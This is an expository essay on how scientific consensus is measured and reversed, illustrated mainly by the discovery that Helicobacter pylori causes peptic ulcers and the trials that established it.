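# Reversals of Scientific Consensus and What They Teach About Revising Expert Opinion

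## What counts as a reversal of scientific consensus

A reversal of scientific consensus happens when experts reject, rather than just qualify, a claim or piece of advice they had accepted. Examples from medicine, nutrition and environmental science differ widely in what changed and in what kind of evidence changed it.

Doctors blamed peptic ulcers, open sores in the lining of the stomach or the duodenum just below it, mainly on stress and lifestyle when Barry Marshall and Robin Warren discovered the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* in patients' stomachs in 1982. When the two won the Nobel Prize for the discovery, the Nobel Assembly (2005) attributed more than 90% of duodenal ulcers and up to 80% of stomach ulcers to the infection.

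The cholesterol case is different because the government withdrew a piece of advice. The 2010 US dietary guidelines recommended eating no more than 300 mg of cholesterol a day. The next edition, the *2015-2020 Dietary Guidelines for Americans*, dropped the limit because there wasn't adequate evidence to set any number. *Guidelines diminish cholesterol worries* (ACP Internist, 2015) reported that the edition's advisory committee no longer thought the evidence supported the old figure.

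### How to tell that specialists agree

A consensus is agreement among most specialists in a field that a claim is settled enough to build on. It requires neither unanimity nor certainty. Specialists who share a consensus mostly stop testing the claim and use it as a premise for further work. Nobody announces when this happens, so finding out whether a consensus exists means looking for signs of it.

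The obvious way to find out whether scientists agree is to ask them. Vickers, Adamo and colleagues (2024), in *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion and extent of agreement*, emailed 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries and asked how far they agreed with the statement that science had established "beyond reasonable doubt" that a virus causes COVID-19. About a third replied, a high rate for such surveys, and 93.2% of the 6,807 respondents agreed. The rest do not all doubt that a virus causes the disease, since some respondents hold that nothing in science is ever beyond reasonable doubt, some choose "neutral" to avoid answering, and some enjoy being contrary.

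At Argentina's national research council, only 78% of scientists agreed at first. When the team asked again, using a Spanish sentence that left out "beyond reasonable doubt", 142 of 143 respondents agreed. Fewer people answered the second time, so the comparison is imperfect, but the wording probably accounts for most of the gap. Vickers and colleagues therefore treat 93% agreement as a baseline for a solid consensus in their survey, which seems more sensible than expecting 100%. They also note that opinion can differ by country. From the 1930s to the 1950s, geologists in the United States, Britain and Australia tended to dismiss continental drift, while those in South Africa were more open to it. A survey confined to one country could have found a consensus that the world's geologists did not share.

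Official statements are easier to find than surveys but harder to interpret. Many come from a Delphi process, in which organisers ask a chosen panel to vote on a list of statements over successive rounds. The organisers also choose what level of agreement counts as consensus. *Foundations for consensus on establishing a unified definition of death* set the threshold at 75%, and *International Expert Consensus Statement on Chronic Endometritis*, which concerns an inflammation of the womb lining, set it at 70%. *Diagnosis, Treatment and Long-Term Management of Vitamin B12 Deficiency in Adults* set it at 50%, but required the lower end of the margin of error to clear that mark. The endometritis organisers also reworded any statement that failed and put it to the panel again. That is a reasonable way to find wording that people can accept, but it means readers can tell little from the word "consensus"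 in a document's title about how many experts agreed or how readily.

Literature reviews measure consensus by counting papers instead of polling scientists. The Journalist's Resource, a guide for reporters, points to one such review that found more than 99% agreement in the peer-reviewed literature that humans are causing climate change. Counting papers avoids the problem that only some scientists answer emailed surveys. But papers rarely state the exact claim being tested, and a search across several years can miss what scientists think now. Someone also has to decide how to classify each paper. Carbon Brief's *Dispelling myths and silently shaping progress* describes how the economist Richard Tol attacked the method behind one well-known count of climate papers while accepting its conclusion that the consensus was overwhelming.

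Researchers can also look for agreement without reading the papers, by mapping the citations between them. Shwed and Bearman (2010), in *The Temporal Structure of Scientific Consensus Formation*, treated each paper as a point and each citation as a line between points. During a dispute, papers tend to fall into camps that cite mainly their own side, and the divisions between camps explain much of the shape of the network. As consensus forms, those divisions matter less. Shwed and Bearman traced this change for claims now regarded as settled, including that smoking causes cancer and that coffee does not. Critics objected that the method does not separate approving citations from hostile ones, and Shwed and Bearman responded in *Symmetry Is Beautiful*. The objection is fair, because two camps that constantly criticized each other's papers would also be densely linked.

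*Can LLMs extract scientific consensus* (2026) combines language models with citation networks to map support for rival explanations of high-temperature superconductivity, taking each paper's date into account. In the recent literature on copper-based superconductors, support has grown for explanations based on ordered patterns of electric charge. Such a shift in opinion is not a reversal, because the field had no consensus to reverse.

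### Claims, advice, refinements and headlines

The ulcer case is a reversal of a factual claim, because doctors replaced their view of what causes ulcers with an incompatible one.

Advice is a recommendation to act, based on evidence and on judgements about costs, risks and feasibility. It can therefore differ widely from what the evidence alone might suggest. About half of all people carry *H. pylori*, and 10 to 15% of carriers get an ulcer at some time, but the Nobel Assembly warned against treating every carrier because indiscriminate use of antibiotics would breed resistant bacteria.

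The guidelines limit added sugar to 10% of daily calories. That number was based on how many calories remain once a person has eaten enough of everything else, and on data about how much sugar Americans eat, not on the discovery that harm begins at 10%. A committee could change a number like that without any scientist changing their mind about what sugar does to the body. A committee can also withdraw a number and keep the direction of the advice. The edition that dropped the 300 mg limit on cholesterol reversed that specific recommendation, but it still recommended eating as little cholesterol as possible within a healthy diet.

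Medicine uses a narrower term, "medical reversal", for an established practice that a randomised trial finds to be no better than an earlier or lesser standard of care. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* counts a practice as established if it was in regular use outside research, even if it was not widespread. So a medical reversal need not overturn a consensus, although some do.

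A refinement keeps the core of an accepted claim but changes its size, scope or conditions. Whether a change counts as a refinement or a reversal can depend on how the old claim is stated. *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus* (Peterson, Connolley and Fleck, 2008) describes how geologists long believed in four short ice ages separated by long warm periods, until cores taken from ice caps and the ocean floor in the mid-twentieth century showed nearly the opposite, long ice ages with short warm spells. This refined the claim that ice had repeatedly advanced and retreated, but reversed the claim that there had been four short ice ages. Someone can therefore make science look less reliable by stating old claims narrowly, or more reliable by stating them loosely. To prevent this, reviewers need to state the claim in its supporters' own words before they judge what became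 of it.

Some supposed reversals involve no change of expert opinion. Magazines of the 1970s ran stories about a coming ice age, and later writers mistook these for the view of climate scientists. Peterson and colleagues went through the scientists' papers and found that they gave more attention to warming than to cooling.

### Kinds of study, and what each can show

Laboratory work examines cells, tissues, microbes or animals under controlled conditions. It is the best way to find a mechanism, the steps by which a cause produces its effect, but it cannot show how much that mechanism matters in people's ordinary lives. Sometimes there is also no good animal to work with. *H. pylori*, for example, lives only in humans, and by 2005 researchers had only recently found a substitute host, the Mongolian gerbil.

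A randomised trial assigns people to treatments by chance, so the groups differ only by luck and by the treatment. If one group does better by more than luck would explain, the treatment is the likely reason. Mariani and Pêgo-Fernandes (2014) describe two limits of such trials in *Observational studies*. Strict control over who takes part can make the results hard to extend to other patients, and some trials would be unethical, such as assigning people to smoke to see who gets lung cancer.

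Trials are expensive and slow when the outcome is death or a heart attack, so researchers often measure a surrogate, an outcome they expect to change along with the one they care about. Blood pressure is a surrogate for heart disease. A surrogate can mislead if a treatment improves it without helping the patient, so a trial that counts deaths carries more weight than one that measures blood pressure. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration approved the cancer drug bevacizumab for advanced breast cancer in 2008 under an accelerated programme, then withdrew that approval in 2011 after further evidence showed that patients on the drug did not live longer.

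When a trial is impossible, researchers can run a cohort study, which follows people who chose their own exposures, such as what to eat or whether to smoke, and compares what happens to them. The result is usually a relative risk, the risk in one group divided by the risk in another, so 1 means no difference. If 20 in 1,000 smokers and 10 in 1,000 non-smokers develop some disease, the relative risk is 2. It would also be 2 if the figures were 20 and 10 in a million, so relative risk alone is not enough to judge how much to worry. Cohort studies suit common diseases. *Analyzing the Relationship between Cohort and Case-Control Study Results* explains that to study a rare one, researchers must follow a very large number of people for a long time, and many drop out.

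In a case-control study, researchers find people who already have a disease and similar people who do not, then compare their past exposures. This is quick and works well for rare diseases, but it cannot show how common the disease is, as *Observational Study Designs* notes, so it yields an odds ratio instead of a relative risk. Suppose 40 of 100 patients had the exposure, compared with 25 of 100 healthy people. The odds of exposure are 40/60 and 25/75, so the odds ratio is 2. For rare diseases, the odds ratio is close to the relative risk. The design's weakness is that it relies on looking back. *Synthesis challenges in complex evidence*, a critique of reviews on face masks, singles out recall bias, in which patients remember the past differently from healthy people, and selection bias, in which the two groups were never comparable.

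Both designs share a deeper problem, confounding, which is a false or distorted association produced by a third factor linked to both the exposure and the outcome. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), in its draft *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence*, gives the example that old people with high levels of vitamin D in their blood do better on tests of physical function. The vitamin may help them, or less frail people may spend more time outdoors, where sunlight raises their vitamin D. Researchers can adjust for frailty if they have measured it, but they can rarely measure every confounding factor.

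Observational studies suggested that statins, the common cholesterol-lowering drugs, often damage muscle, but randomised trials did not confirm this. *Interpretation of vaccine associated neurological adverse events* quotes an estimate that a prominent editorial on the supposed harm led patients to stop taking statins, causing at least 2,173 extra heart attacks, strokes and similar events over ten years.

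*Core concepts in statistics and research methods*, a guide for anaesthetic research, says that observational studies are "inherently unable" to settle questions of cause. That is about right for a single study but too strong for a whole body of evidence. Scientists accept that smoking causes lung cancer, although no one ever ran a trial that assigned people to smoke. Confidence can build when studies with different designs, populations and weaknesses agree with one another and with a known mechanism.

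A meta-analysis combines the numerical results of several studies of the same question, usually giving larger studies more weight. This helps reduce the effect of chance and expose outliers, but it cannot remove an error the studies share. If ten cohort studies all fail to separate the effects of vitamin D from those of good health, pooling them will produce a very precise wrong answer.

### Bayes' rule

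How far should a new study move someone who already has an opinion? Bayes' rule gives the answer for an ideal reasoner:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds a person gave the claim before seeing the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of that evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose a specialist thinks a drug has a 20% chance of working, or odds of 1 to 4. A trial then reports a benefit. If such a trial would report a benefit 80% of the time when the drug works and 10% of the time when it does not, the likelihood ratio is 80/10, or 8. Multiplying the original odds by 8 gives new odds of 8 to 4, or a probability of about 67%.

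The same favourable result could instead come from a cohort study in which healthier patients tended to choose the drug. Because of this confounding, even a useless drug would look effective in, say, 40% of such studies, so the likelihood ratio is only 80/40, or 2. The odds that the drug works rise to 2 to 4, and the specialist should still think it probably does not work. A favourable result from a second cohort study with the same flaw should not double the odds again, because after the first such result, the second was likely whether or not the drug works.

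## Peptic ulcers: the experiments and trials that showed a bacterial cause

### The acid theory

Before the 1980s, most specialists thought that stomach acid caused peptic ulcers. They believed that digestive juice ate into a lining too weak to resist it, and that stress and smoking mattered because they increased the acid or weakened the lining. Hektoen International's *The rise and fall of the peptic ulcer* (2026) traces the theory's motto, "no acid, no ulcer", to Karl Schwarz in 1910. Five years later, Bertram Sippy introduced a diet of hourly milk and cream with alkaline powders. Gastroenterologists and surgeons took for granted that treatment should reduce acid. *The 2005 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine* (Van Der Weyden, Armstrong and Gregory, 2005) describes how, for most of the century, they argued about which drugs and operations did this best.

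There were good reasons to think that stomach acid caused ulcers. As the philosopher Paul Thagard points out in *Ulcers and Bacteria I* (1997), people who produced more acid were more likely to get ulcers. Patients with Zollinger-Ellison syndrome, a rare disorder in which the stomach releases extreme amounts of acid, also get them. Cimetidine, a drug introduced in the 1970s, blocks one of the body's signals for releasing acid. *Cimetidine treatment of duodenal ulceration* (1978) reported a trial in which 85 patients took either cimetidine or a placebo for six weeks. Ulcers healed in 84% of those on the drug and 38% of those on the placebo, and the patients whose ulcers did not heal had higher acid output than the rest. The acid theory therefore had a mechanism, a correlation and a controlled trial behind it, which is more support than many accepted medical claims have.

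The weakness of this treatment was that ulcers often came back. In *Double-blind comparison of cimetidine and placebo in the maintenance of healing*, Bardhan, Saul and colleagues (1979) followed patients whose duodenal ulcers had healed. Even among those who kept taking cimetidine, 4 of 29 relapsed within six months. In a later trial, 12 of 13 patients who stopped taking it relapsed within a year. Doctors attributed this to a lifelong constitutional tendency to ulcers, which the drugs controlled but did not remove. The idea was reasonable, since insulin controls diabetes without curing it. But nobody could say what the tendency consisted of, or why some people made too much acid.

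### From biopsies to a culture

Until the 1970s, most stomach tissue reached pathologists from operations or autopsies, often with the lining already decayed. Flexible endoscopes then let doctors take small fresh samples, or biopsies, from living patients. In *The Discovery and Pathology of H pylori*, Warren (1999) recalls noticing an odd blue line along the surface of the badly inflamed lining in one biopsy in June 1979. At higher magnification, the line looked like bacteria. Colleagues at Royal Perth Hospital disagreed until a silver stain showed vast numbers of bacteria.

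Warren then examined every stomach biopsy that came in and found the bacteria in almost half the samples from the antrum, the lower part of the stomach. Wherever he found the bacteria, he also found gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining. To check this, he searched the files for antral biopsies that pathologists had recorded as normal, and found 20. Only one contained the bacteria, and it also showed gastritis, which the original pathologist had miscoded.

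Most of Warren's colleagues thought the gastritis came first and the bacteria colonised the stomach afterwards. His samples could not rule this out, because clinicians usually took them from ulcers, tumours and other damaged spots. He needed tissue from parts of the lining that looked intact, which Barry Marshall, a trainee who joined the work in 1981, could obtain.

*Unidentified curved bacilli in the stomach of patients with gastritis* (Marshall and Warren, 1984) reports a study of 100 patients who came for endoscopy. Each patient gave two extra samples of intact antral lining, one to examine under a microscope and one to culture for bacteria. Separate departments coded the results, and nobody saw a patient's complete record until the statistician had all the data.

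The first 34 attempts at growing the bacteria failed. Laboratory staff were throwing the culture plates away after two days, which makes sense for throat swabs because other microbes soon overrun them. Over the Easter weekend of 1982, staff were busy with an outbreak of resistant *Staphylococcus* and left a set of plates in the incubator. They returned to find small transparent colonies. The plates had been there for six days according to the 1984 paper, or four or five according to later accounts. Warren adds that the incubator had a leak, and that culture became a reliable test once they fixed it. In this study, the bacteria grew from only 11 of 96 samples. Those 11 were enough to show that the organism was a new species, and with a pure culture, researchers could test drugs against it and try to infect a host with it.

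Warren and Marshall announced the bacteria in two letters to *The Lancet* in June 1983 and published the full results a year later. Of the 40 patients with active gastritis (inflammation with an influx of white blood cells called neutrophils), 38 had the bacteria, compared with 2 of the 31 with no inflammation. All 13 patients with duodenal ulcers were infected, as were 18 of the 22 with stomach ulcers. In the whole group, 58 patients carried the bacteria. If duodenal ulcers were unrelated to infection, all 13 of those patients would be infected in fewer than 1 in 2,000 such studies. The link between bacteria and gastritis also held among patients without ulcers, which counts against the idea that the bacteria merely grew in ulcer craters.

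This was strong evidence of an association, but the study had looked at each patient only once and could not show whether the infection or the disease came first. Awkwardly, half of the patients whose stomachs looked normal through the endoscope were infected too. Marshall and Warren wrote that their study could not prove cause and effect, though they believed the bacteria caused gastritis and probably ulcers. A further clue was that, among the drugs that healed ulcers, only a bismuth compound seemed to make relapse less common, and bismuth killed the bacteria. They wrote that the "diathesis", the supposed lifelong tendency to ulcers, "may be a myth".

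### The self-infection and Koch's postulates

Robert Koch, one of the founders of bacteriology, gave his name to a set of tests for whether a microbe causes a disease. In their usual form there are four:

1. The microbe is present in every case of the disease, and absent in healthy hosts.
2. Researchers can isolate it and grow it in pure culture.
3. The cultured microbe produces the disease when it enters a healthy host.
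4. Researchers can recover the same microbe from that host.

The Easter culture met the second of Koch's postulates, which requires growing the suspected microbe in pure culture. The third requires showing that the cultured microbe causes disease in a healthy host, and Marshall had failed to infect any laboratory animal. So in 1984 he had a colleague biopsy his stomach to confirm it was normal, then swallowed about a billion of the bacteria.

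Marshall had no symptoms for five days. Then, according to Van Der Weyden and colleagues, he developed bad breath and morning nausea, and repeatedly vomited stomach juice that contained no acid. A biopsy on the tenth day showed severe gastritis and many of the bacteria. *Attempt to fulfil Koch's postulates for pyloric Campylobacter* (1985), the published account, describes him only as "a volunteer". In *Helicobacter pylori*, Marshall (2014) admits he was too embarrassed to name himself. (The bacterium was first thought to be related to *Campylobacter* and was renamed *Helicobacter pylori* in 1989.)

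Marshall's experiment showed that the bacterium could inflame a healthy stomach, so it didn't need damaged tissue to settle in. That answered the main objection to Warren's biopsies. It didn't show that the bacterium causes ulcers, because Marshall never had one, and his gastritis had largely cleared up by the fourteenth day. The step from gastritis to ulcers was still a proposal, and the 1985 paper presented it as one. Popular accounts often treat the experiment as proof that bacteria cause ulcers, and Hektoen International comes close, writing that it proved the bacterium "a primary causative agent".

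Other infections also suggest that the bacterium causes gastritis. Arthur Morris in New Zealand repeated the self-experiment and, as Warren recalls, took years to get rid of the resulting gastritis. According to the textbook *Helicobacter pylori* (2001), edited by Mobley, Mendz and Hazell, researchers measuring stomach acid in the 1970s apparently spread the bacterium accidentally from one volunteer to the next, probably on their tubes. More than half the volunteers in one laboratory developed gastritis and produced much less acid for months. When doctors examined them again more than 15 years later, they still had the bacterium, but most had no symptoms and few had developed ulcers.

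A review, *Helicobacter pylori in peptic ulcer* (1995), therefore concluded that researchers had met Koch's postulates for gastritis but not for ulcers. It suggested that the volunteers' circumstances may not have favored ulcers, or that no experiment had lasted the many years an ulcer might need to develop. Researchers later produced ulcers by infecting Mongolian gerbils, and the 2001 textbook counts this as fulfilling the postulates in an animal. Read strictly, the first postulate still fails because so many healthy people carry the bacterium. It also fails for tuberculosis, since most infected people never fall ill. Thagard argues that meeting the postulates is sufficient to establish a cause but far from necessary. The ulcer case supports this, since most specialists accepted the bacterial cause on other evidence.

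Skeptics also wanted to know how anything could live in the stomach, where even *Salmonella* dies within minutes. Part of the answer, already in the 1984 paper, was that the bacteria lie under the mucus that coats the stomach wall, where conditions are close to neutral. They also make large amounts of urease, an enzyme that splits urea, a waste product present in stomach juice, into carbon dioxide and ammonia. The ammonia neutralises acid around the bacterium and also damages the cells of the stomach wall. Marshall and Warren missed the enzyme at first, and their 1984 paper lists the bacterium as lacking it. Urease later became the basis of a simple test for the bacterium, in which patients swallow urea made with labelled carbon and doctors check their breath for that carbon.

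### The eradication trials

If the bacterium causes ulcers, getting rid of it should stop them from coming back. Marshall, Goodwin and colleagues (1988), in *Prospective double-blind trial of duodenal ulcer relapse after eradication of Campylobacter pylori*, tested this on 100 patients who had a duodenal ulcer and the infection. They randomly assigned patients to eight weeks of cimetidine or bismuth. For the first ten days, patients also took the antibiotic tinidazole or a placebo. All treatment stopped after the eight weeks, and doctors examined the patients by endoscopy in weeks 10, 22, 34 and 62, and whenever symptoms returned.

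The full report, which Warren reprints, gives these results for each treatment. The last column covers only patients whose ulcers had healed by week 10.

| Treatment | Infection eradicated | Relapse within 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Cimetidine and placebo | 0 of 22 | 12 of 13 |
| Cimetidine and tinidazole | 1 of 29 | 18 of 22 |
| Bismuth and placebo | 6 of 22 | 8 of 15 |
| Bismuth and tinidazole | 19 of 27 | 5 of 20 |

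Tinidazole did almost nothing without bismuth, because the bacteria quickly became resistant to it. Marshall and colleagues then grouped the patients by infection instead of treatment and found that 84% of those still infected relapsed, compared with 21% of those whose infection had gone.

That last comparison is striking, but it isn't randomised. Patients were assigned their drugs at random, but whether the infection cleared could also depend on the patient. Someone who took every pill on time, for instance, might have been more likely to lose the infection and also to stay well for other reasons. The randomised comparison between bismuth and cimetidine avoids this problem, but doctors already thought that bismuth protected the stomach lining directly, so its lower relapse rate might have had nothing to do with bacteria. The bismuth and placebo group provides some evidence against this,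 though from only 14 patients whose ulcers healed. Of the 8 who were still infected, 7 relapsed, compared with 1 of the 6 who were not.

A critic named Lam questioned whether the trial was really blind, since bismuth darkens the mouth and stools, and objected that it counted the return of symptoms as a relapse. Marshall, Warren and Goodwin replied that they had stopped all drugs two weeks before the first follow-up endoscopy so that any staining would fade. The pathologist and the microbiologist had also worked independently, and endoscopy had found an ulcer in 74% of the relapses. The reply is convincing on the main result, because a few misjudged relapses could not produce a gap between 84% and 21%.

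Hentschel and colleagues (1993), in *Effect of ranitidine and amoxicillin plus metronidazole*, avoided the bismuth problem by testing a treatment without bismuth. All 104 patients had the infection and a recurrent duodenal ulcer, and took ranitidine, an acid-lowering drug similar to cimetidine, for six or ten weeks. Half also took two antibiotics for 12 days, and half took identical-looking placebos. The infection was eradicated in 46 of the 52 patients on antibiotics, compared with 1 of the 52 on placebo.

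After six weeks, ulcers had healed in 92% of the antibiotic group and 75% of the placebo group. Over the next 12 months, they came back in 4 of 50 patients who had taken antibiotics (8%) and 42 of 49 who had not (86%), a relative risk of about 0.09. In absolute terms, antibiotics prevented a relapse in nearly eight of every ten patients who took them. Side effects, mainly diarrhoea, occurred in 15% of patients.

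Relapse was a better test than healing because both theories could explain healing. Many ulcers heal without active treatment, and lowering acid helps an ulcer heal whatever caused it. But if ulcers came from a lifelong tendency to make too much acid, there is no obvious reason why 12 days of antibiotics should affect relapse a year later, long after every patient had stopped taking ranitidine. An infectious cause would predict that lasting effect. In terms of Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio was close to 1 for the healing results and very large for the relapse results.

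The 1988 and 1993 trials make it less likely that the antibiotics worked by killing some other microbe. In the 1988 trial, the antibiotic tinidazole, taken with cimetidine, failed to clear *H. pylori*, and 18 of 22 patients relapsed. In the 1993 trial, the ulcer came back in 1 of the 46 patients who had lost the infection, compared with 45 of the 53 who still had it. These comparisons are not randomised, but it is hard to think of another microbe that would survive and disappear in step with *H. pylori* under such different drugs.

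There was less evidence for stomach ulcers than for duodenal ulcers. *Effect of treatment of Helicobacter pylori infection on the long term recurrence* (1992) reported a trial that added two antibiotics and bismuth to ranitidine, but only 26 of its 109 patients had stomach ulcers.

In February 1994 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) asked an independent panel to judge the evidence. In *Helicobacter pylori in Peptic Ulcer Disease* (NIH, 1994), the panel wrote that the bacterium's role in causing gastritis was well established. It was more cautious about ulcers, because there was no animal model at the time and most infected people never developed an ulcer. The panel considered the drop in ulcer relapses after the bacterium was eradicated the strongest evidence, and concluded that infection appeared to play "an important contributory role".

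The panel was less hesitant in its advice, recommending antibiotics along with an acid-lowering drug for every ulcer patient with the infection, whether they had a first ulcer or a recurrence. This makes sense because the trials had directly shown that patients who took antibiotics relapsed far less often, and doctors could rely on that result without knowing how the bacterium causes an ulcer or why it usually doesn't. The panel did not extend the advice to infected people without ulcers, since no trial had shown that treatment helped them.

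### What else causes ulcers

The bacterium is a cause of ulcers in the sense that removing it prevents most recurrences in infected patients. Infection alone does not always cause an ulcer, and the NIH panel suspected that differences between patients and between strains explain which carriers get one.

Acid is still part of the explanation. *Trends in incidence, prevalence, and mortality of peptic ulcer disease in Asia* (2026) describes an ulcer as a kind of self-digestion, in which acid and pepsin overwhelm the lining's defences. Infection can weaken those defences and, in some people, increase acid. According to the 2001 textbook, gastritis in the antrum reduces somatostatin, a hormone that restrains the release of gastrin, the hormone that stimulates acid. That would explain why people with ulcers often did make more acid, as the old theory held. So "no acid, no ulcer" still holds fairly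 well. But doctors gave up the belief that acid, stress and a weak constitution were the root of the problem, and they stopped suppressing acid indefinitely in patients whom two weeks of antibiotics could cure.

It's less obvious how an infection in the stomach causes an ulcer in the duodenum. One possibility is that extra acid flows down from the stomach. Another is that patches of the duodenum grow stomach-like tissue, which the bacterium can then colonise. Marshall and colleagues found such tissue at the edge of the ulcer in 92% of the patients they could assess, and found the bacterium in about half of the patches.

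The other main cause is non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs), a family of painkillers that includes aspirin and ibuprofen. They block production of prostaglandins, which help protect and repair the lining. Thagard attributes 35% of stomach ulcers to these drugs. The two causes can also combine. Warren's wife got stomach pain when she took NSAIDs for arthritis. She could tolerate them after treatment for *H. pylori*. Hers is only one case, but it shows why doctors look for the infection even when a painkiller seems to explain the trouble. Ulcers can also follow severe burns, head injuries and major surgery. Doctors call these stress ulcers, but the stress is physical and has little to do with a demanding job.

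The discovery does not account for the whole decline in ulcers. According to an essay in Hektoen International, ulcers became far more common between 1850 and 1950, then began to decline years before any drug could have made much difference. The essay attributes both trends to social conditions that changed the age at which people caught the bacterium, which is plausible but hard to test now. *Global burden and risk factors of peptic ulcer disease* (2025) credits new treatments with the decline of the past 20 to 30 years, and they surely helped. But because ulcers were already declining before these treatments, the trend can't be used to measure how much they helped. The case for antibiotics rests on trials, and falling hospital admissions alone would be weak evidence.

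Recent sources broadly agree about the causes. The Japanese Society of Gastroenterology's *Evidence-based clinical practice guidelines for peptic ulcer disease 2026* still name *H. pylori* and NSAIDs as the two major ones, but also report a rise in ulcers with no known cause and ulcers from other *Helicobacter* species. *Trends in incidence, prevalence, and mortality of peptic ulcer disease in Asia* attributes more than half of all ulcers to *H. pylori*. *Global trends and future predictions of gastrointestinal ulcers in youth* (2025) attributes over 90% of duodenal ulcers to it, as the Nobel Assembly did, but also cites a review of six US trials in which about 27% of ulcer patients had neither the infection nor a history of NSAID use.

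These percentages depend on how common the infection is in the population, so they can differ without being inconsistent. Suppose a country has 100 ulcers a year, 90 caused by *H. pylori* and 10 by everything else. If infections fall by half, there will be 45 ulcers from the bacterium and still 10 from other causes, so the share from other causes will rise from 10% to 18%. This may explain some of the reported rise in unexplained ulcers. A falling share for *H. pylori* would then be a sign that the bacterial theory was right and that doctors had acted on it.

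Doctors now look for the cause of an ulcer before treating it, by testing for the infection and asking about painkillers. The Japanese guidelines base the choice of treatment on both, along with any history of ulcers or bleeding. Infected patients take a combination of antibiotics with a proton pump inhibitor, a more powerful successor to cimetidine. The main difficulty is antibiotic resistance, which also spoiled the tinidazole and cimetidine arm in 1988. *Gender and age differences in the global burden of peptic ulcers* (2025) reports that resistance is increasing, so a combination that used to clear the infection may no longer do so.

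## Peptic ulcers: why the bacterial idea was dropped and how fast it was accepted

Bacterial theories of ulcers had failed several times on their merits before 1983, and after that most specialists changed their minds about as fast as the trials came in. There is some truth in the popular version of the story, in which a young doctor, Barry Marshall, knew the cure and the profession refused to listen. Weintraub (2010), in *The Doctor Who Drank Infectious Broth, Gave Himself an Ulcer*, wrote that the medical elite were wrong about ulcers and "didn't want to hear otherwise". Despite the title, what Marshall drank gave him gastritis, not an ulcer.

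### Palmer's study

Doctors had been finding bacteria in human stomachs since the nineteenth century. In 1938 James Doenges found spiral bacteria in 43% of the stomachs he examined at autopsy. Two years later, Stone Freedberg and Louis Barron confirmed this and noted that a silver stain made the bacteria easier to see. In 1954 Eddy Palmer, a prominent American gastroenterologist, looked for them in stomach samples from 1,180 people, about a fifth of them healthy, and found none. Palmer concluded that the bacteria others had seen were swallowed contaminants, common in stomachs only around the time of death.

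Palmer used haematoxylin and eosin, the standard dyes for showing tissue structure, which show this bacterium poorly. Pollock (2014), in *From Dyspepsia to Helicobacter*, thinks Palmer would probably have found the bacteria with a silver stain, and blames the study for ending research on them for a generation. This is the usual account, and philosophers have based models of research communities on it.

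Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease and its relevance*, asked whether any such research was left for Palmer to end. They searched PubMed, a large index of medical papers, for English-language papers from 1943 to 1953 on the causes of peptic ulcers. They then searched the text of 162 papers for "bacter" and "spiroch" (as in spirochaete, a spiral bacterium) and read each match in context. Only four papers mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and three of those named them among many others. The string "acid" appeared in 145 of the papers.

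The four papers are better evidence than the 145, because a paper can mention stomach acid without blaming it for ulcers, and Radomski and colleagues don't report checking the context of "acid" as they did for "bacter". But a broader search of PubMed supports the same conclusion. It found 10 papers that mentioned both peptic ulcers and bacteria in 1943–1953 and 13 in 1954–1964. If Palmer had ended an active line of research, the number should have fallen. Most of the first ten papers were about something else, such as infections after an ulcer had perforated.

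The analysis covers only papers in English, mostly from the United States, and the team could not obtain 21 of the 184 they wanted. Software had assigned the subject labels for 80 of the search results without human checking, so the search may have missed some papers on bacteria. Citation records from the period are also too sparse to show how many people relied on Palmer. And because the search starts in 1943, it can't show when interest faded, or whether there had ever been much. Still, a thriving field of research would probably have left more trace in the main journals. Palmer may have discouraged a few people from looking for bacteria, but most had already stopped.

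### What had already gone wrong

Early supporters of the bacterial idea had blamed the wrong bacteria. In the 1900s Fenton Turck linked ulcers to *Bacillus coli*, but nobody could reproduce the results. Edward Rosenow then reported producing ulcers with streptococci, but other researchers tried the same technique and failed.

Rosenow also looked in the wrong place. According to the theory of focal infection, bacteria in the teeth, tonsils or sinuses spread through the blood and caused disease elsewhere, so doctors treated patients by cutting out the source. Critics pointed out that surgeons could never remove every possible source, and that many people with such infections were healthy. The theory had lost its standing by about 1940. Kimball Atwood writes in Science-Based Medicine that some psychiatrists had meanwhile decided that bacteria in the mouth caused insanity, and had patients' teeth,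 tonsils and even colons removed. Doctors who remembered this had reason to be wary of anyone else who blamed an unexplained disease on bacteria.

The acid theory, by contrast, led to treatments that worked. The surgeon Lester Dragstedt showed that strong acid could cause ulcers by itself. In 1943 he introduced vagotomy for ulcers, an operation that cuts the nerve that stimulates the stomach to release acid. According to Radomski and colleagues, vagotomy remained the most effective and reliable treatment until the late 1970s. Its success supported the acid theory and made the search for another cause seem less urgent.

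Psychological theories were popular too. In 1934 Franz Alexander proposed that ulcers came from suppressed wishes, such as a desire to be fed, and other doctors soon described an "ulcer type" of person. Ulcers became so common among soldiers in the Second World War that British doctors called them "war ulcers". This seemed to support the theory that stress caused ulcers, but on the Eastern Front they were rare among front-line soldiers and more common among those further back.

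By 1950 many specialists thought ulcers had several causes that worked together. Albert Sullivan and Thomas McKell expressed this as a ratio, with everything that promotes ulcers (personality, emotional upsets, heredity and so on) on top and the patient's resistance on the bottom. They considered acid essential and didn't mention bacteria. So besides losing to the acid theory, as many accounts suggest, the bacterial idea had dropped off a long list of possible causes.

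### Whether the idea still deserved study

Šešelja and Straßer argue in *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease* that the bacterial idea was still worth investigating in the 1950s, even if it was not yet worth believing. They reject the philosopher Kevin Zollman's view that researchers who gave it up after Palmer's study had followed proper scientific practice. Freedberg and Barron had already explained, in a paper Palmer cited, why silver was a better stain for these bacteria. Anyone who read both papers could have proposed repeating Palmer's study with silver. Šešelja and Straßer also think there were workable replies to the other objections, including the claim that nothing could live in stomach acid.

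They are right about Palmer. The stain Palmer used couldn't show the bacteria, so testing as many as 1,180 people didn't help. In terms of Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio was close to 1, because Palmer would have found nothing whether or not the bacteria were there.

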